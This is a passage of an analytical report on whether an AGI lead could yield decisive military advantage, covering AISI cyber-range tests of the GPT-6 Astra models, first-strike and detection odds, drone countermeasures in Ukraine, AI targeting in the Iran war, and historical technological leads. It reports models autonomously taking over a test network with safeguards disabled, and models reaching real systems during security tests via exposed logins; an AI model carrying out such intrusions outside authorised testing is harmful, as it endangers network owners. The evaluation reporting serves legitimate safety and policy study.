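GPT-6 Astra's total leaves out a twelfth run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports median times and computing costs of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

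AISI was also struck that the two models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. This matters for the claim about a first strike because a rival's most valuable networks are unlikely to have only widely known weaknesses.

Other measurements also show rapid progress. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real systems. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed on more than 60 percent. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding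 past earlier projections*. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the first rate and increase nearly sixfold at the second.

The low cost of the December attacks may matter as much as their success rate. At $168 per attack, a state could attack 10,000 networks like Zero Energy for $1.68 million, and could attack them all at once if it had enough chips.

### Alarms, air gaps and unfamiliar machines

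AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so its results overstate the danger from criminals using the public version. This makes little difference when assessing a national lead, because a government with its own model could switch off the safeguards too.

The setup error is more important. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first getting in. The December results are therefore better evidence that AI can take over a network from inside than that it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

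Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. The April test also did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. A first strike needs secrecy far more than an ordinary break-in does, because one discovery could warn the whole country. Suppose an attacker has to hide in 20 networks for the 30 days before a war, and each network's defenders have a 1 percent chance per day of noticing. The attacker has a 74 percent chance of staying hidden in any one network, but only about one chance in 400 of staying hidden in all 20.

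AI could improve those odds by shortening the wait. If it could break into all 20 networks on the day of the attack, the chance of going unnoticed in all of them would be about 82 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours makes this a serious possibility for networks like Zero Energy. But AI could also help defenders notice intruders, and a 1 percent daily chance of detection may be far too low for a military network in a crisis.

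All the December successes came on a single network, Zero Energy, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models would succeed on other networks. Zero Energy was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would have more ways in but take longer to search.

Military systems differ even more. Many of the most sensitive have an air gap, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Weisiger writes that AGI would have no reliable way to cross one. People have occasionally done it, as when the Stuxnet worm reached an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a USB stick, and damaged centrifuges there. That operation required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and someone to carry the worm in. Iran later replaced the centrifuges. An AI can write the malicious software for such an attack, but it would still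 need people or already infected equipment to deliver it.

Secrecy is another obstacle. An AI attacking an ordinary company can draw on published information about common software. It would know much less about a Chinese air-defence network that runs on specially built machines. The models solved Zero Energy partly by experimenting, and on an unfamiliar military network each failed experiment might reveal the intrusion. Spies could help by stealing designs or a working copy of the equipment, so the attack's success would depend heavily on the quality of the leader's prewar intelligence.

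Nobody has published a comparable test against such targets, so none of this is evidence that the models would fail against them. AISI calls the December results "a floor, not a ceiling", and an AGI leader would by definition have more capable models. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, because tests without them are becoming too easy to show differences between good models.

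Real networks can also be weaker than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Such lapses would help a first strike, but the strike would also have to defeat organisations with better security.

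### Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine

Russia's long campaign against Ukraine is the closest thing to a wartime test. In 2015 and 2016, cyberattacks on the Ukrainian power grid left hundreds of thousands of people without electricity. Although the attackers had got into the right networks, engineers restored power within hours, in 2015 partly by working switches by hand at the substations.

NotPetya, which Russia released in 2017, did more permanent damage. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but victims had no way to get their files back. The Ukrainian government survived the attack, though Withers puts the worldwide damage at over $10 billion. The malware began with Ukrainian businesses and spread across the world, so its makers could not confine it to their target.

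Many experts therefore expected a sweeping cyber offensive to be decisive in the 2022 invasion. Around the time the first troops crossed the border, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine found other ways to communicate and kept fighting. Withers concludes that cyberattacks played "a relatively modest role" in the invasion. Weisiger adds that no cyberattack has disabled a whole society, even though Russia had every incentive to use all its cyber weapons.

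Withers blames the shortage of skilled labour and time. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and hackers have to coordinate it with an army whose plans keep changing. If each attack took 5,000 hours, preparing 200 of them would keep 500 hackers busy for a year. If the army then attacked a different city, much of that work might be useless.

In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) gives two further reasons why cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, and complicated secrecy rules have hindered them. He expects AI to ease both of these constraints and, most of all, the shortage of experts.

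Uncertainty about a cyberattack's effects may be harder to remove. A commander who sends aircraft past an enemy radar has to know that the radar will be off when they arrive, and even an AI that had rehearsed the attack on an imperfect copy of the network could not be sure of that.

Ukraine's experience is weaker evidence about an AGI lead than it first appears. Russia had no such lead, and AI agents may soon do in a day what took its hackers months. Ukraine had also spent years learning from earlier attacks. Russia may have held back in the first days because it expected to govern the country soon, and later it could bomb power stations instead, which take much longer to repair than computers. Even so, Russia got into important networks several times and Ukraine recovered each time, a problem that more hackers would not have solved.

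### Finding flaws and repairing them

AI can find software flaws for maintainers as well as attackers. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) attributes these figures to a speech by the head of the NCSC. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

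Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. None of them exploited a new kind of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent against organisations that neglected basic precautions. A software patch protects only those who install it, and some hospitals and factories run old machines that they cannot easily update.

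Withers gives three reasons why AI could help attackers more than defenders. The most capable AI is expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford to check all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on a few. AI could also automate whole attacks, from choosing a target to damaging it. And AI still makes mistakes, which hurt defenders more. An AI that wrongly shuts down part of a power company's network harms the company it was protecting, whereas an attacker who crashes the same network by accident loses little. Withers considers the outcome unsettled and argues that governments can influence it.

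His argument about cost is persuasive for theft and blackmail, where one successful break-in may be enough. It is much weaker for a splendid first strike. An attacker that wants to disable a whole country has to search nearly as many systems as the defenders do and succeed in nearly all of them. Defenders can also share repairs. Once someone fixes a flaw in Linux, every organisation that installs the update is safe from it, and the attacker has to find another way into each.

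Burdette and colleagues at RAND conclude that AI may favour cyber defence in the long run. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts a long-term advantage for defenders, partly because AI should make intruders easier to detect, but with openings for attackers in the meantime. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that AI could help overstretched security teams respond to attacks. That could shorten recovery, which a first strike would have to prevent.

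*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) is more cautious. It examines nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders and 48 others about cyber conflict, and identifies 44 ways AI could change the balance. Some help attackers and some help defenders, and the study finds no single answer. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on any long-run forecast, including RAND's, though an AGI leader might not have to wait that long to act.

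### Attacking before others have patched

The leader's best opportunity would come soon after its AI learned to find flaws that nobody else could. Suppose a planned attack on one network depends on three separate flaws, and the rival independently finds and repairs 10 percent of its flaws each month. The chance that all three are still open is 73 percent after one month and 15 percent after six.

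A capable enough AI could replace the lost routes with new ones, as the Astra models' original research suggests. The leader would then need fewer stored attacks and could wait longer. But it would have to keep checking hundreds of networks for changes, and every check would risk discovery.

The leader would also have to decide whether to fix the flaws it found in its own computers. Both sides use much of the same software, so a flaw in Linux exposes American systems as well as Chinese ones. Publishing a repair would let the rival install it too, but keeping the flaw secret to use in an attack would leave the leader's own companies exposed to anyone else who found it. The leader could quietly repair only its most important military systems, though the more systems it repaired, the harder the secret would be to keep.

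Rivals may not stay behind for long. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI treats the gap between the best closed models and downloadable ones as time for defenders to prepare. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. By August 2026, downloadable models had matched the cyber performance that closed models had reached four months earlier. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. A leader whose AI suddenly improved might keep its lead longer, though perhaps not long enough to get into every network it needed.

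### Support for other forces

A cyber lead would be most valuable to a state that had other forces ready to use it. Turning off a country's air-defence radars for six hours would not defeat the country, but it might let hundreds of aircraft through to destroy the radars permanently. The cyberattack would be useful even if the victim could recover from it, because bombs would do the lasting damage. Withers expects fully automated cyberattacks to become far more useful for supporting invasions, since AI could prepare them in hours and adapt them when the army's plans changed. Russia lacked this ability in 2022, so its failure is a poor guide to what an AGI leader could do in the opening days of a war.

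There is much less evidence that a cyber lead could disable a major power by itself. AISI measured whether models could take over a network, but not how long the owner would need to restore it. In Ukraine, owners usually restored their networks before the attackers could gain much from the disruption. To achieve what Mitre described, an AI would have to take over thousands of networks at once, including some it could not reach from outside, and then keep a large country's engineers from repairing them. A small state with few engineers, poor backups and most of its services on a handful of networks would be much easier to disable.

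## New weapons and countermeasures in Ukraine and Iran

Battlefield weapons also lose some of their effect once the enemy has had time to study them. Russia and Ukraine have repeatedly adapted to each other's drones since 2022, and researchers have recorded enough dates to estimate how long each advantage lasted. The war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, adds a case in which one side was far richer and had much better AI. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of CNAS cites both wars as evidence that drones and AI are eroding American military superiority.

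### Piloted drones and jamming

In spring 2022, Ukrainian soldiers used Mavics, Chinese camera drones made for hobbyists, to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers, which drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (2026), a French Institute of International Relations study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues.

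Early in 2023, both armies in Ukraine began to rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches the drone's camera feed through goggles and flies the drone and its explosive into the target. During that year, jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to devices weighing 1 to 30 kilograms.

Drone makers responded to jamming by changing frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, reports that in 2023 most drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer helps only if it covers the frequency in use, so each new band forced the defenders to buy more jammers. They still don't have enough to cover the whole range.

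At the same time, Ukraine's annual drone production grew about 900-fold. Seven companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. Ukraine made more than 2 million FPV drones in 2024, and more than 500 companies made 4.5 million drones in 2025. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 percent in 2025.

Molloy puts the recent share at about 80 percent, and attributes to drones 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. These figures are rough, and Molloy writes elsewhere in the same study that artillery still causes most casualties. The discrepancy may arise partly because drones often find targets and correct the gunners' aim, so the same casualty could be attributed to both.

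### Fibre-optic control

On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on military radio, reported that some Russian FPV drones were trailing a fibre-optic cable. The pilot's commands travelled down the cable, so jammers had no radio link to attack. Ukrainians reproduced the design within a week.

Ukrainian manufacturers had thought of the fibre-optic drone first. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, a 10-kilometre spool would have cost $20,000, far too much for a single-use weapon. Both countries bought their spools from China, but Russia began mass production in November 2024. Ukraine copied the drone in a week but struggled to increase its output and took much longer to match Russia's numbers.

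The cable is heavy, slows the drone down and catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Ukrainian soldiers shot down slow-moving fibre-optic drones with shotguns. Even so, Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reported in August, 17 months after Beskrestnov's discovery, that no countermeasure worked on a large scale. By January 2026 these drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and Russian ones have since reportedly reached 65.

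Russia used unjammable weapons, together with glide bombs and long-range drones, to cut Ukrainian supply routes. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* concludes that this probably made possible the Russian advances near the city of Pokrovsk. But Russia took ground slowly. The campaign took months, and afterwards Russia still had to prepare an offensive against Ukraine's main belt of fortified cities in the region.

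### AI-assisted guidance

AI-assisted terminal guidance software provided another way around jamming. The pilot chooses a target, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. Kostiuk and colleagues found that in 2024 even simple guidance programs hit moving vehicles and dug-in positions more often than pilots did by hand.

Better software can partly substitute for higher production. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. If new guidance software doubled the share that hit their targets, Ukraine would do as much extra damage as it would with another 200,000 drones a month.

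However, the AI used so far is modest. It mostly recognises targets, corrects routes and sorts through video, while people decide whether to kill. Ukrainian units have flown coordinated groups of three to eight drones, far smaller than the swarms of thousands that Scharre expects.

### Nets, dispersal and interceptors

Jamming could not stop drones guided by cable or software, so defenders went back to physical protection. They hung nets, fitted improvised armour to vehicles and gave soldiers shotguns. Infantry began to move in groups of two or three, too small to be valuable targets for enemy drone pilots. Heavy drones carried food and ammunition to the trenches at night, and ground robots brought back the wounded.

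Some ways of evading drones need no advanced technology. Russian assault troops began riding motorcycles, and a Ukrainian drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that five out of ten riders usually got through. In November 2025 a Russian column drove towards Pokrovsk under thick fog that blinded Ukrainian drones for several days.

Interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air, required more invention. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a first-person-view (FPV) drone in February 2024. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptors in 2025 and was supplying about 1,500 a day early in 2026, at $1,000 to $5,000 each. Many target the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds.

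*Russian Drone Warfare* (2025) describes how Russia responded by flying its Shaheds higher and mixing in cheap decoys. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers were also fitting drones with radio detectors to help them escape interceptors. Ukraine was still stopping 92 percent of Shaheds in May 2026. At that rate, 40 drones in a raid of 500 would get through, enough to wreck a power station. Raising the rate to 96 percent would halve that number.

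### How long each advantage lasted

The dates allow rough estimates of how long each innovation worked before the enemy had a useful answer.

| Innovation | Enemy's answer | Time before the answer | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drones, spring 2022 | Truck-mounted jammers, 2022 | A few months | Still essential for finding targets |
| Radio-controlled FPV drones, early 2023 | Portable jammers, during 2023 | Under a year | Still effective on new frequencies |
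| Portable jammers, mid-2023 | Fibre-optic drones, first seen March 2024, mass-produced from November | 9 to 17 months | Still useful against radio-controlled drones |
| Fibre-optic drones, March 2024 | Shotguns and barriers, but nothing on a large scale by August 2025 | At least 17 months | Ranges still growing in 2026 |
| AI-assisted guidance, 2024 | Nets and interceptors, but no known electronic answer | Unclear | Still improving |
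| Interceptor drones, February 2024 | Radio detectors on Russian drones, October 2025 | About 20 months | 92 percent of Shaheds stopped in May 2026 |

Countermeasures usually reduced the advantage these weapons gave without ending it, and none of the weapons became useless. Countermeasures also took longer to develop than talk of weekly innovation suggests. Makers of long-range drones told Molloy that a major modification takes them four to six weeks. Front-line units described changes every week, but most of these were small adjustments to preserve an existing advantage, such as switching to a new frequency. Molloy's evidence comes from 38 interviews with Ukrainians and Australians, and none with Russians. Some of the interviewees make drones and have reason to emphasise how quickly they work.

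Armies adapt more slowly when they have to build something large. The United States took years to respond properly to roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Scharre writes that the military fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about a year and a half once the defence secretary made them a priority in 2007.

Some advantages have lasted. Ukraine had almost no navy, but with explosive drone boats and missiles it sank 13 Russian ships in two years and damaged dozens more. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that the boats pushed back a much stronger fleet and reopened Ukraine's export routes, but did not give it control of the Black Sea. Ukraine's long-range drones also hit at least 15 oil refineries between January and May 2026 and shut down between a third and 40 percent of Russia's refining capacity, but Russia kept fighting.

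### American targeting in Iran

Ukraine and Russia were fairly evenly matched, but the United States and Iran were not. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on a single map, marks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike each one.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, made a more modest comparison, calling the attack nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. The number of targets struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, so the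 increase cannot be attributed to AI alone.

Exercises in 2023 and 2024 show the software's contribution more clearly. A team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. However, the team was not under fire, and no enemy was trying to deceive it.

The effect of Claude, the language model in Maven, is less certain. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said language models made targeting five times faster and image recognition made it ten times faster. Lacey's figures are the reverse, which suggests that neither account is based on careful measurement.

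The speed may have contributed to mistakes. American forces accidentally struck a girls' school, and Defense One (2026) took this as a sign that Maven lets targeting run faster than people can check it. Human planners have hit the wrong buildings too, so we can't tell from one accident whether AI raised the error rate. But an AGI leader that wanted to use AGI's full speed would have to let machines do more of the checking.

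### What survived the bombing

By the ceasefire on 8 April, the United States had carried out more than 13,000 strikes. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) announced that the strikes had destroyed more than 85 percent of Iran's defence industry and most of its ballistic missiles and launchers. The Pentagon had earlier cited a 90 percent fall in Iranian missile and drone attacks. Attacks can fall because the weapons are gone or because Iran is saving or hiding them.

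American intelligence agencies reached a very different conclusion in May. Officials said Iran still had about 75 percent of its mobile launchers and 70 percent of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and had reopened almost all of its underground stores. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites*, citing the New York Times, added that 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz were accessible again. These figures come from leaked classified assessments that outsiders cannot check. If they are roughly right, much of the bombing closed tunnels that Iran later dug out. Maven could help find a tunnel entrance, but it could not make a bomb reach missiles deep inside a mountain.

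Iran also hit back, launching over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days. It killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was an E-3, a $300 million radar plane, and the United States has only 15 of them left.

Defending against the attacks used up about half of America's Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which are designed to stop ballistic missiles. Scharre stresses the cost. A Shahed costs about $35,000, or perhaps only $7,000, while a Patriot costs $4 million. The table uses Scharre's and Molloy's prices and assumes every interceptor hits.

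| Interceptor | Price | Cost per dollar of a $35,000 drone | Cost per dollar of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | $1,000 to $5,000 | $0.03 to $0.14 | $0.14 to $0.71 |

These ratios leave out the value of whatever the drone would have hit, and a Patriot that saves an E-3 is worth its price. The United States could have afforded the $17.6 billion needed to fire a Patriot at each of the 4,400 drones, but it could not have built the missiles in time. Scharre expects that replacing even the missiles it used will take years. The cheap interceptors in the bottom row suggest that better design could make interceptors both cheaper and faster to produce.

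### The standoff after the ceasefire

The White House declared that American forces had achieved their core military objectives in 38 days. In June, Scharre thought the United States had not achieved its objectives, because Iran's government was still in place and still had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported in August that two rounds of diplomacy had brought only pauses in the fighting.

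According to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Iran struck at least 15 commercial ships in the two weeks before 3 December, and the United States had lost 69 drones by then. Iranian officials privately admit that they lack the means to attack American warships. The US Navy blockades Iran's ports and has guided more than 4,000 merchant ships out through the Strait of Hormuz. Yet CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

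The United States could strike almost anywhere in Iran and still could not make its government give in. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so nuclear deterrence cannot explain this result. However, the United States did not try to conquer Iran, and an AGI leader with large robot armies might be more willing to try.

### Whether drones and AI erode the American edge

Scharre argues that cheap drones need no special technology, so rivals can build them in large numbers. Military AI comes mostly from commercial companies, and he estimates that Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Armed forces take longer than that to put a new model to use, so adopting AI better than a rival matters more than developing it first. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military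 technology.

The Iran war strongly supports Scharre's argument about drones but gives much less support to his argument about AI, because Iran did its damage with simple weapons while AI helped the side that was already stronger. His argument about AI also depends on the technology continuing to spread quickly, which might not happen if a government kept an AGI secret. Scharre himself expects autonomous swarms to act with a speed and coordination that human pilots could never match. The first state to field them would have a real advantage until others caught up.

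### If one side adapts much faster

The war in Ukraine is a poor test of a large technological lead. Russia and Ukraine had similar technology and bought many of the same Chinese components, so each could usually copy or counter what the other did. Both were also weak in the air, which left more of the fighting to small drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that when opponents with equal technology fight for survival, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can settle the war. A state with AGI might never let a war become that even.

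Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and Ylli Bajraktari write in their introduction to Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues' *Offset-X Evolved* (2025) that "the fastest learner, iterator, and adaptor wins." They imagine sensors, AI and cheap drones working in a loop to observe, learn and act faster than any enemy who relies on people.

AI could matter by letting one side introduce new tactics faster than the enemy can counter them. Suppose the enemy needs six weeks to counter each new tactic. A side that introduces one every six weeks has one working advantage at a time. If AI lets it introduce one every day, it has 42, and the enemy may be too overwhelmed to work out what is killing its soldiers. Neither Ukraine nor Iran faced new tactics at anything like that rate.

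The fibre-optic drone suggests that the supply of parts can limit such a loop. Ukraine had the idea in 2022 and could copy the Russian version in a week, but it had to wait for affordable cable. A faster designer would have had to wait too, unless it found a substitute. New software avoids this delay, so an AGI leader could probably adapt fastest in guidance, radio and planning. It would still need some time in combat to learn whether a change worked against the enemy's current methods.

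The enemy also does not have to answer each of the 42 tactics separately, because spreading out, digging in and moving at night or in fog protect soldiers against many weapons at once, including ones they have never seen. Iran could not fight the air force attacking it, but its tunnels preserved most of its missiles. A leader would gain much more from adapting quickly if it could also defeat these general defences, for example with swarms of drones small enough to search every trench and tunnel. Fibre-optic drones, which already fly down stairwells and into basements, are an early step towards this.

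## Historical cases of new weapons and technological leads

New weapons in Ukraine gave one side an advantage for months. Earlier, some states had a weapon to themselves for years, and others fought enemies whose equipment was decades or centuries behind. How much the lead helped these states depended on its size, how long it lasted and how the rival responded.

### HMS Dreadnought

When Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906, no other battleship could match her. She carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and her steam turbines made her about three knots faster. Britain had built her in little more than a year.

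Germany's first equivalent of HMS Dreadnought, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted less than three years. Britain could do little with that lead, because a few ships could not force Germany to change its policy. The new design also made older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of those than anyone else. Germany now had a chance to compete in a class where Britain led by a handful of ships instead of dozens. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year.

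Britain kept its lead in dreadnoughts by building more of them than Germany did. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 28 to Germany's 16. The British lost more ships and men, but the German fleet returned to port and the British blockade continued. Germany then relied on submarines, which came close to cutting off Britain's supplies in 1917.

This case is weak evidence about the effects of a large lead, because other navies already had most of the technology. Japan had started building a battleship designed to carry only heavy guns several months before Britain did. But the case shows that a breakthrough can destroy the leader's existing advantages along with the rival's. If an American AGI found a cheap way to sink aircraft carriers, and China copied it three years later, the United States would have more to lose than China.

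### German rockets and jets

Germany had a longer lead in rockets. It first fired the V-2, a ballistic missile, at Paris and London in September 1944. The missile fell faster than sound, so people on the ground had no warning, and no defence could stop it. The Allies had no comparable missile until they captured German rockets and engineers.

Germany fired about 3,000 V-2 missiles, which carried roughly a tonne of explosive each and often missed by miles. Together they delivered less tonnage than Allied bombers dropped on Dresden over a few days in February 1945. British intelligence used double agents to send false reports of where the missiles were landing, which led the Germans to aim short of central London. Allied troops ended the attacks by capturing the launch areas. By most estimates, more people died as forced labourers building the V-2 than died in its attacks.

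Germany's Me 262 jet fighter entered combat in the summer of 1944. Burdette and colleagues credit it with a nine-to-one advantage over the best American fighter. Germany built about 1,400, but seldom had more than 200 ready to fly. Under Lanchester's square law, 200 aircraft with that advantage match 600 ordinary ones, and the Allies had thousands. Germany was short of the metals that jet engines need, so the engines wore out after about 25 hours of flying or less. Allied pilots learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets as they took off or landed. Britain put its own jet fighter, the Meteor, into service the same summer, so Germany's lead in the underlying technology was small.

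Both German weapons came late in a war that Germany was already losing, so they are a poor test of what a leader could do with time and resources. They also lacked technologies that would have made them more dangerous. A V-2 that missed by five miles did little harm to an army, but long-range missiles with nuclear warheads became the most feared weapons of the Cold War. In 1945 Germany had the missile, but only the United States had the bomb. An AGI leader might advance in several fields at once and not have to wait for a complementary technology.

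### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This monopoly was not enough to control the Soviet Union, which in those four years tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

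The atomic bomb was terrifying, but the United States had very few. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was assembled, and a team of specialists needed about two days to put one together. The Air Force had only around 30 bombers able to carry them. The bombers could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States and return, so an attack would have depended on bases in countries such as Britain. The crews also had poor maps of the Soviet Union and would have faced Soviet fighters. If half of the 50 bombs had reached their targets, they would have hit 25 places in the Soviet Union, which was the largest country in the world.

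American officers doubted that even a bigger attack would work. In May 1949 a committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. But it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Soviet army to lose the ability to overrun Western Europe.

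The Soviet army was Moscow's main answer to the American atomic bomb. The United States cut its armed forces by about 85 percent by 1947, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article. The Soviet Union demobilised too, but kept far more troops within reach of Western Europe. If the United States had launched an atomic attack, it could therefore have lost the allies it was trying to protect. Soviet diplomats also took care not to look frightened, while Soviet scientists, helped by spies inside the American programme, worked on a bomb of their own. In July 1949 the CIA thought they would most probably succeed in mid-1953, but they succeeded less than two months after that estimate.

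Few Americans wanted to start another war, least of all against a country that had just been their ally. President Truman kept the atomic bombs in civilian hands and refused to treat them as ordinary weapons. Some people argued for using the nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. An AGI leader might have fewer scruples than Truman, or expect to win with far fewer deaths.

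The American nuclear monopoly probably brought some benefits. It let the United States promise to defend Western Europe without keeping a huge army there, and it may have discouraged Moscow from shooting at the aircraft that supplied West Berlin, though nobody can know what Stalin would have done otherwise.

The shortage of bombs explains only part of the result. By the mid-1950s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had few that could reach American territory, so the American advantage in usable force was greater than it had been during its nuclear monopoly. Yet the United States did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. The Soviet Union could still devastate Western Europe, and it cared more about Hungary than the United States did.

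An AGI leader with the world's best designs but only a handful of weapons would be in a similar position. Until it built more, its rival could threaten the leader's allies, as the Soviet army did.

### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner bases his idea of what an AI lead would do on the Gulf War, a much more one-sided case. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one of the largest armed forces in the world. It had 63 ground divisions and about 750 combat aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Strategy of Desert Storm*. The United States assembled a coalition in Saudi Arabia, bombed Iraqi forces for nearly six weeks from January 1991, and then freed Kuwait in a 100-hour ground war.

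*Situational Awareness* puts the Gulf War's toll at 292 Coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, with 31 Coalition tanks lost and more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner attributes this disparity to a 20- to 30-year technological lead in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights, which he says "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". He thinks a short lead in superintelligence could create a similar gap.

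*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), the most detailed study of why the Coalition lost so few people, counts 795,000 Coalition troops and finds that they clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre, contrary to Aschenbrenner's claim that the Coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. The technological gap varied. Iraq's best tank, the T-72, was only about 12 years older than the American M1A1, though many other Iraqi tanks were designs from the 1950s.

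Coalition losses were still unusually low. Biddle counts 240 deaths, fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high. The most accurate published forecast of American casualties was three times too high, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections were reportedly 200 times too high.

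#### Air power or ground forces

Many people concluded that aircraft had won the Gulf War, a view Lewis states outright in *The Persian Gulf War*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Air Power*, an official study by independent scholars concluded more cautiously that air power had assured victory but had not achieved it alone. The study also described bombing failures that people had played down during the war.

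The bombing destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre and just under 60 percent of its artillery, and wrecked much of its air defence and command network. But around 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than a quarter of its tanks to the bombing. Most of the conscripts at the border surrendered quickly, while Guard units stayed at their weapons and counterattacked. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back, more than Germany had in Normandy in July 1944.

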